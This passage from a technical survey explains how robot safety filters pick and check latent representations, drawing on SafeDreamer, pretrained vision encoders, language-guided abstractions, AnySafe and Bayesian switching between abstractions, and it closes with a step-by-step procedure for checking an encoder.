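The method's main drawback is that it learns from failures. Even with the model, the robot hand dropped nearly 4,800 pens, which is acceptable in simulation but not if each drop injures someone. The method also misses some hazards. The model would label a spill under floor mats as safe as a dry floor, because a fall never follows it. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the start of a long one-way track towards danger also counts as safe, because the unsafe state is many steps away. The labels do not distinguish degrees of harm either, so a scratched bowl and a burnt hand would count equally.

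### Predicting cost inside a world model

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built the safety labels into a world model. From each latent, their networks predict the image, the reward and a cost, so errors in predicting cost also train the encoder. The agent then imagines many action sequences and adds up the predicted cost of each. If $J$ is the predicted cost over $H$ steps, $L$ the length of an episode and $b$ the cost limit, a sequence counts as safe when

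$$\frac{J}{H}\,L<b.$$

For example, a predicted cost of 0.03 over 15 steps corresponds to 2 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If enough sequences satisfy the condition, the agent favours those with the highest reward. If not, it favours those with the lowest cost. Some versions also subtract a multiple of the predicted cost from the reward, and adjust the multiple according to the costs the agent actually incurs.

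Huang and colleagues report nearly zero safety cost on various simulated tasks, including some where the agent receives only camera images. *FOSP* (2024) keeps the cost predictor but trains on recorded data before fine-tuning the policy. It compares the result with a fine-tuned SafeDreamer on unseen real-world tasks.

In the maze, adding safety labels to the world model's loss preserved little information about the block. That result may not apply to SafeDreamer, because its world model is also trained to reconstruct images, which favours representing a large obstacle. Neither the safety labels nor image reconstruction favours representing a small cue that has never preceded a safety violation.

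In the maze, the advantage of a separate safety encoder grew as the safety limit became stricter. When Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters to accept at most 0.2% of hazards instead of 2%, the filter on the safety latent rejected 28% of safe actions, compared with 64% for the jointly trained latent and 67% for the planner latent.

### Starting from pretrained features

A safety encoder can start from a pretrained vision network instead of learning visual features from only a few recorded failures. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that other developers had trained on large image or video collections. It compares an encoder trained from scratch with pretrained networks that were either frozen or fine-tuned while training the safety filter.

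The table shows results for the most consistent of these networks, a version of DINOv2 that summarises each image in one vector. In the three simulated tasks, a humanoid robot must put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl, a car must steer around two obstacles, and another car must reach a goal in an arena with hazards. Each cell gives the average number of violations per episode and the success rate over 50 episodes.

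| Filter's encoder | Apple in bowl | Two obstacles | Arena with hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98, 36% | 8.18, 98% | 61.06, 100% |
| Trained from scratch | 2.82, 2% | 5.96, 98% | 36.04, 28% |
| Pretrained, frozen | 1.28, 34% | 4.96, 98% | 48.62, 44% |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned | 0.42, 44% | 0.60, 98% | 30.68, 26% |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons across encoders and tasks. But in the arena, the fine-tuned filter prevented only half of the violations and stopped the car from reaching its goal in about three-quarters of episodes. A designer who looked only at violations would miss this loss in task performance.

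Fine-tuning also changes the latents, so a world model trained on the old ones must be retrained, which takes one to two days per task and encoder on one graphics card. Tabbara and colleagues therefore use a learned critic to evaluate the proposed action directly, without predicting the next latent. Running the filters takes little compute by comparison. Each decision took at most 19.3 milliseconds, and the largest set of networks occupied 611 megabytes.

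A representation can help a classifier recognise failures well and still be a poor basis for a filter. Another version of DINOv2 keeps a separate vector for every patch of the image, 75,284 numbers in total. On the apple task after fine-tuning, failure scores computed from these patch features correlated with the true labels at 0.62, compared with 0.45 for the summary vector. But the filter using the patch features had 4.62 violations per episode, hardly better than no filter, while the one using the summary vector had 0.42. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the many redundant numbers make it hard to learn a safety value, which has to account for future failures as well as current ones. If so, compression helped the filter even though it removed information.

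An earlier study by Yang and Sibai (2024), *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, used frozen pretrained networks on videos of simulated car accidents. The resulting safety filters were competitive with filters given the vehicles' true positions. But the researchers evaluated them on recordings, so the filters' decisions never affected what happened next.

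### Naming what matters

People can often identify a hazard before it causes a failure. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn a task description into a state abstraction. The method converts the image into a list of objects and their positions, uses the language model to identify which objects and colours matter for the task, and produces a mask with ones for the relevant pixels and zeros for all others. A policy then learns from demonstrations using the mask in place of the original image.

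One of Peng and colleagues' simulated tasks is to sweep an object across a table while avoiding an obstacle, so the abstraction has to include both. They report that the language model's abstractions resembled those that people designed, took a fraction of the time, and made policies more robust when misleading correlations changed. They also used the method on a four-legged robot with an arm. The simulator supplied the exact outline and description of every object, but a real robot would have to get these from vision software, which can make mistakes.

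If the language model leaves out a hazard that the instruction doesn't mention, such as the hob, the mask removes it completely. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), which builds on the method, attributes its ability to generalise to the language model's prior knowledge of which situations to treat alike. That knowledge can cover hazards the robot has never encountered, but the chance of missing at least one rises with the number of hazards. If a kitchen contains five hazards and the model has an independent 5% chance of overlooking each, it overlooks at least one in about 23% of such kitchens.

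Naming the right object may not be enough either, because a mask for "hob" is the same whether the hob is hot or cold. To preserve the difference, someone would have to name the red light. Peng and colleagues suggest replacing the binary mask with a graded map that could mark areas to avoid.

One safeguard, used in one version of the method, is to have a person review the proposed list and add or remove items. This takes time for each task but can catch omissions that the person recognises. The other safeguard is to give the policy the original image along with the mask. A hazard missing from the mask then stays available, but so do the distractors that the mask was meant to remove, and the policy still has to learn to use the hazard cue.

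### A constraint supplied while the robot is running

Sometimes a user knows what to forbid only after training has ended, as with the owner of the antique glasses. *AnySafe* accepts an image of the forbidden outcome and treats latents that are too similar to it as failures. If $z$ is the current latent, $z_c$ the latent of the user's image and $T$ a small learned network called the projector, the failure score is

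$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\operatorname{sim}\big(T(z),T(z_c)\big),$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The robot counts $z$ as a failure if the score is at or below a threshold, which the researchers calibrate with pairs of images that people would or wouldn't consider the same failure. During training, the filter practises avoiding randomly chosen images from the world model's data, so it needs no retraining when a user supplies a new one.

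The researchers tested this with a simulated car and 50 different constraint images. Balanced accuracy below is the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. The last column shows how often the fallback policy kept the car out of the forbidden region when the car started from a safe state.

| Filter | Balanced accuracy | Failure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for one fixed constraint | 96.5% | 90.8% |
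| AnySafe | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| AnySafe with only projected latents as input | 89.9% | 50.4% |

AnySafe adapted to new constraints with little loss in performance compared with a filter that had to handle only one constraint. The projector was important because similarity between the world model's raw latents did not match which failures the researchers considered similar.

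The last row of the table shows that a representation trained for safety can lose a safety cue in the same way as one trained for a task, because its labels describe only part of what safe control requires. The researchers had trained the projector to compare positions, so it dropped the car's heading, which doesn't affect whether two positions are close but does affect whether the car can still turn away. When the filter received only projected latents, its fallback policy failed about half of the time. AnySafe avoids this problem by using projected latents to measure similarity and the original latents to choose actions.

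In a test with a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table, users indicated forbidden regions with images of objects lying there. The objects entered the forbidden region in less than 2% of recorded states. The researchers also trained three filters for fixed regions. AnySafe recognised a region between these, but none of the fixed filters did. The projector needed 300 labelled recordings, in addition to the 1,300 recordings used to train the world model.

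The method depends on what the latent already contains. If antique and ordinary glasses have the same latent, the filter has to forbid both or allow both. Even if their latents differ, the projector from the sweeping task wouldn't be enough. It was trained on object positions, so given a photograph of an antique glass, it would probably lead the filter to keep objects away from where the glass appears in the photograph. The researchers also limit their claim to constraint images like those in the world model's training data.

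### Changing the abstraction when conditions change

A fixed encoder has to keep every cue that might later matter. *Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions* (Booker and Majumdar, 2022) instead gives a robot several abstractions and lets it switch between them. In the main example, a robot dog follows whichever of two people has a "treat", a printed marker that earns it a reward. One abstraction keeps only the first person's position, and the other keeps only the second person's. Each is a bisimulation as long as the treat stays with the same person.

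The robot doesn't observe directly which abstraction is right, so it keeps a probability $b_t(i)$ for each one and updates it from the reward $r_t$:

$$b_t(i)\;\propto\;p(r_t\mid\phi_i,s_t)\sum_j p(\phi_i\mid\phi_j)\,b_{t-1}(j).$$

The sum allows for the possibility that conditions have changed since the last step, and the first factor measures how well each abstraction $\phi_i$ explains the reward. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the first person has the treat, and the chance of a handover at any step is 20%. Before the next reward arrives, its confidence falls to $0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.2=0.77$. It is close to the first person but gets no reward, which would happen 10% of the time if that person had the treat and always if the second person did. Its confidence then drops to

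$$\frac{0.77\times0.1}{0.77\times0.1+0.23\times1}=0.25,$$

so it switches to the abstraction for the second person.

In 12 trials of about a minute each, the robot dog used the correct abstraction 91% of the time. It took 0.37 seconds on average to detect a handover, and the longest delay in each trial averaged 2.31 seconds. Assuming that changes are less likely reduces mistaken switches but can delay the response to real changes. In a simpler simulation with one change in 500 steps, a robot that assumed conditions would persist with a probability of 0.8 was right 99% of the time, while one that assumed a probability of 0.5 was right 83% of the time because it kept switching back and forth. When conditions changed every ten steps, the first robot's longest delay was 6.8 steps, compared with 2.6 for the second.

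Switching between abstractions avoids one disadvantage of compression because the full observation remains available, so the robot can later use a cue that it ignores now. But someone has to supply the right abstractions in advance. The delivery robot would need one that ignores spills for floors with mats, and one that includes spills for bare floors. If it detects that the mats are gone only from its reward, it has to fall before it switches, as it would with Jong and Stone's options. The designer could instead have the robot check for mats with its camera and choose the abstraction accordingly, but the designer would again have to know that the mats matter.

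### Keeping more than anyone has asked for

None of these remedies directs an encoder to keep cues for hazards that nobody has met or imagined. Failure labels cover only failures that have already happened, and a name, a constraint image or a catalogue of abstractions covers only what someone has already thought of.

The usual approach is to keep a broad representation and act cautiously where experience is lacking. Reconstructing images is one way to keep the representation broad, but it can lose small cues. Reconstructing actions can still miss hazards that the robot doesn't control.

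A representation trained on many tasks and in many places keeps a cue if it mattered in any of them. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (Felix and Yanase, 2026) argues that the variety of data matters here, not just its quantity. It is a position paper from a robot maker and has no experimental results, but a calculation supports the distinction. If one building in a hundred has no floor mats, designers need data from about 300 independently chosen buildings for a 95% chance of including at least one without them. Recording thousands of extra trips in the first ten buildings would not improve that chance.

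Felix and Yanase also propose generating rare dangerous situations artificially, and having a robot stop or hand over control to a person when it recognises a situation as unfamiliar. But they would detect unfamiliar situations with the same latent that the policy uses, so the detector would lack the same information as the policy.

General pretrained features are the easiest way to keep a broad range of information, but they make a new hazard harder to learn from a few examples. Suppose a designer has ten labelled scenes and treats each of DINOv2's 75,284 patch numbers as an independent binary feature. About $75{,}284/2^{10}\approx74$ irrelevant features would match all ten labels by chance. With only 20 features, the expected number is 0.02. Real features are neither binary nor independent, but a broad latent still contains many features that match the labels by chance alongside the real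 cue, and ruling them out takes more labelled examples of the hazard.

Fine-tuning makes the features easier to use but narrows them again, this time towards the labelled failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested each filter on the same kind of failure it had learned from, so we can't tell from their results whether fine-tuned encoders still represent other hazards. Kachaev and colleagues measured a small drop in probe accuracy after fine-tuning a robot model, which suggests that some of the breadth may be lost.

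Designers can get some of the benefits of both broad and task-focused representations by discarding information as late as possible. They can store a broad latent and train small task-focused networks on top of it, one for the policy and one for the filter. If a new hazard becomes known, they only have to train another small network, as AnySafe did with its projector. The drawback is that the broad latent requires more memory and computation.

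A stored cue doesn't protect anyone until a policy or filter uses it, so caution has to cover the time before that, and its price can be worked out for the delivery robot. Corridor A costs 2 per trip with mats and 5 without them if one trip in ten has a spill, while corridor B always costs 3. If $p$ is the probability that the mats are gone, corridor B is cheaper on average when

$$2+3p>3,$$

that is, when $p$ is above one third. A robot that minimises average cost should therefore ignore a mild suspicion. A strict constraint against falls would require corridor B until someone has checked the floor, at an extra cost of 1 for each trip on which the mats turn out to be in place.

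### A procedure for choosing and checking an encoder

1. List the hazards the robot might meet, including those that something in the training environment makes harmless, such as spills under mats. For each one, record or simulate pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, as Mootz and colleagues did with the block.
2. Check whether the raw observations distinguish the scenes in each pair. If they don't, add a sensor or restrict the robot to actions that are safe in both scenes. Thermal images used only in training, as in the wax experiment, are no substitute for a sensor.
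3. Test several latents on the pairs, including one from a broad pretrained encoder, using the kind of network that will act on them. If a filter separates all of 300 randomly drawn pairs, the true failure rate for such pairs is below 1% with 95% confidence.
4. Leave one known hazard out of the safety labels, train again, and test the latent on that hazard's pairs. This gives some indication of what would happen to a hazard missing from the list. If the latent no longer separates the pairs, keep a broader one in reserve.
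5. If no single latent suits both planning and safety, train a separate safety encoder or add a readout of the missing quantity to the loss. Calibrate the filter separately for each hazard, which requires at least 499 recorded examples of each if the limit on accepted hazards is 0.2%.
6. Run the complete robot with the filter in place, and count violations, unnecessary stops and completed tasks. Accuracy on recordings is not a substitute, as the filter on DINOv2's patch features demonstrated.
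7. Repeat the pair tests after any fine-tuning, and whenever the site, the sensors or the safety rules change.
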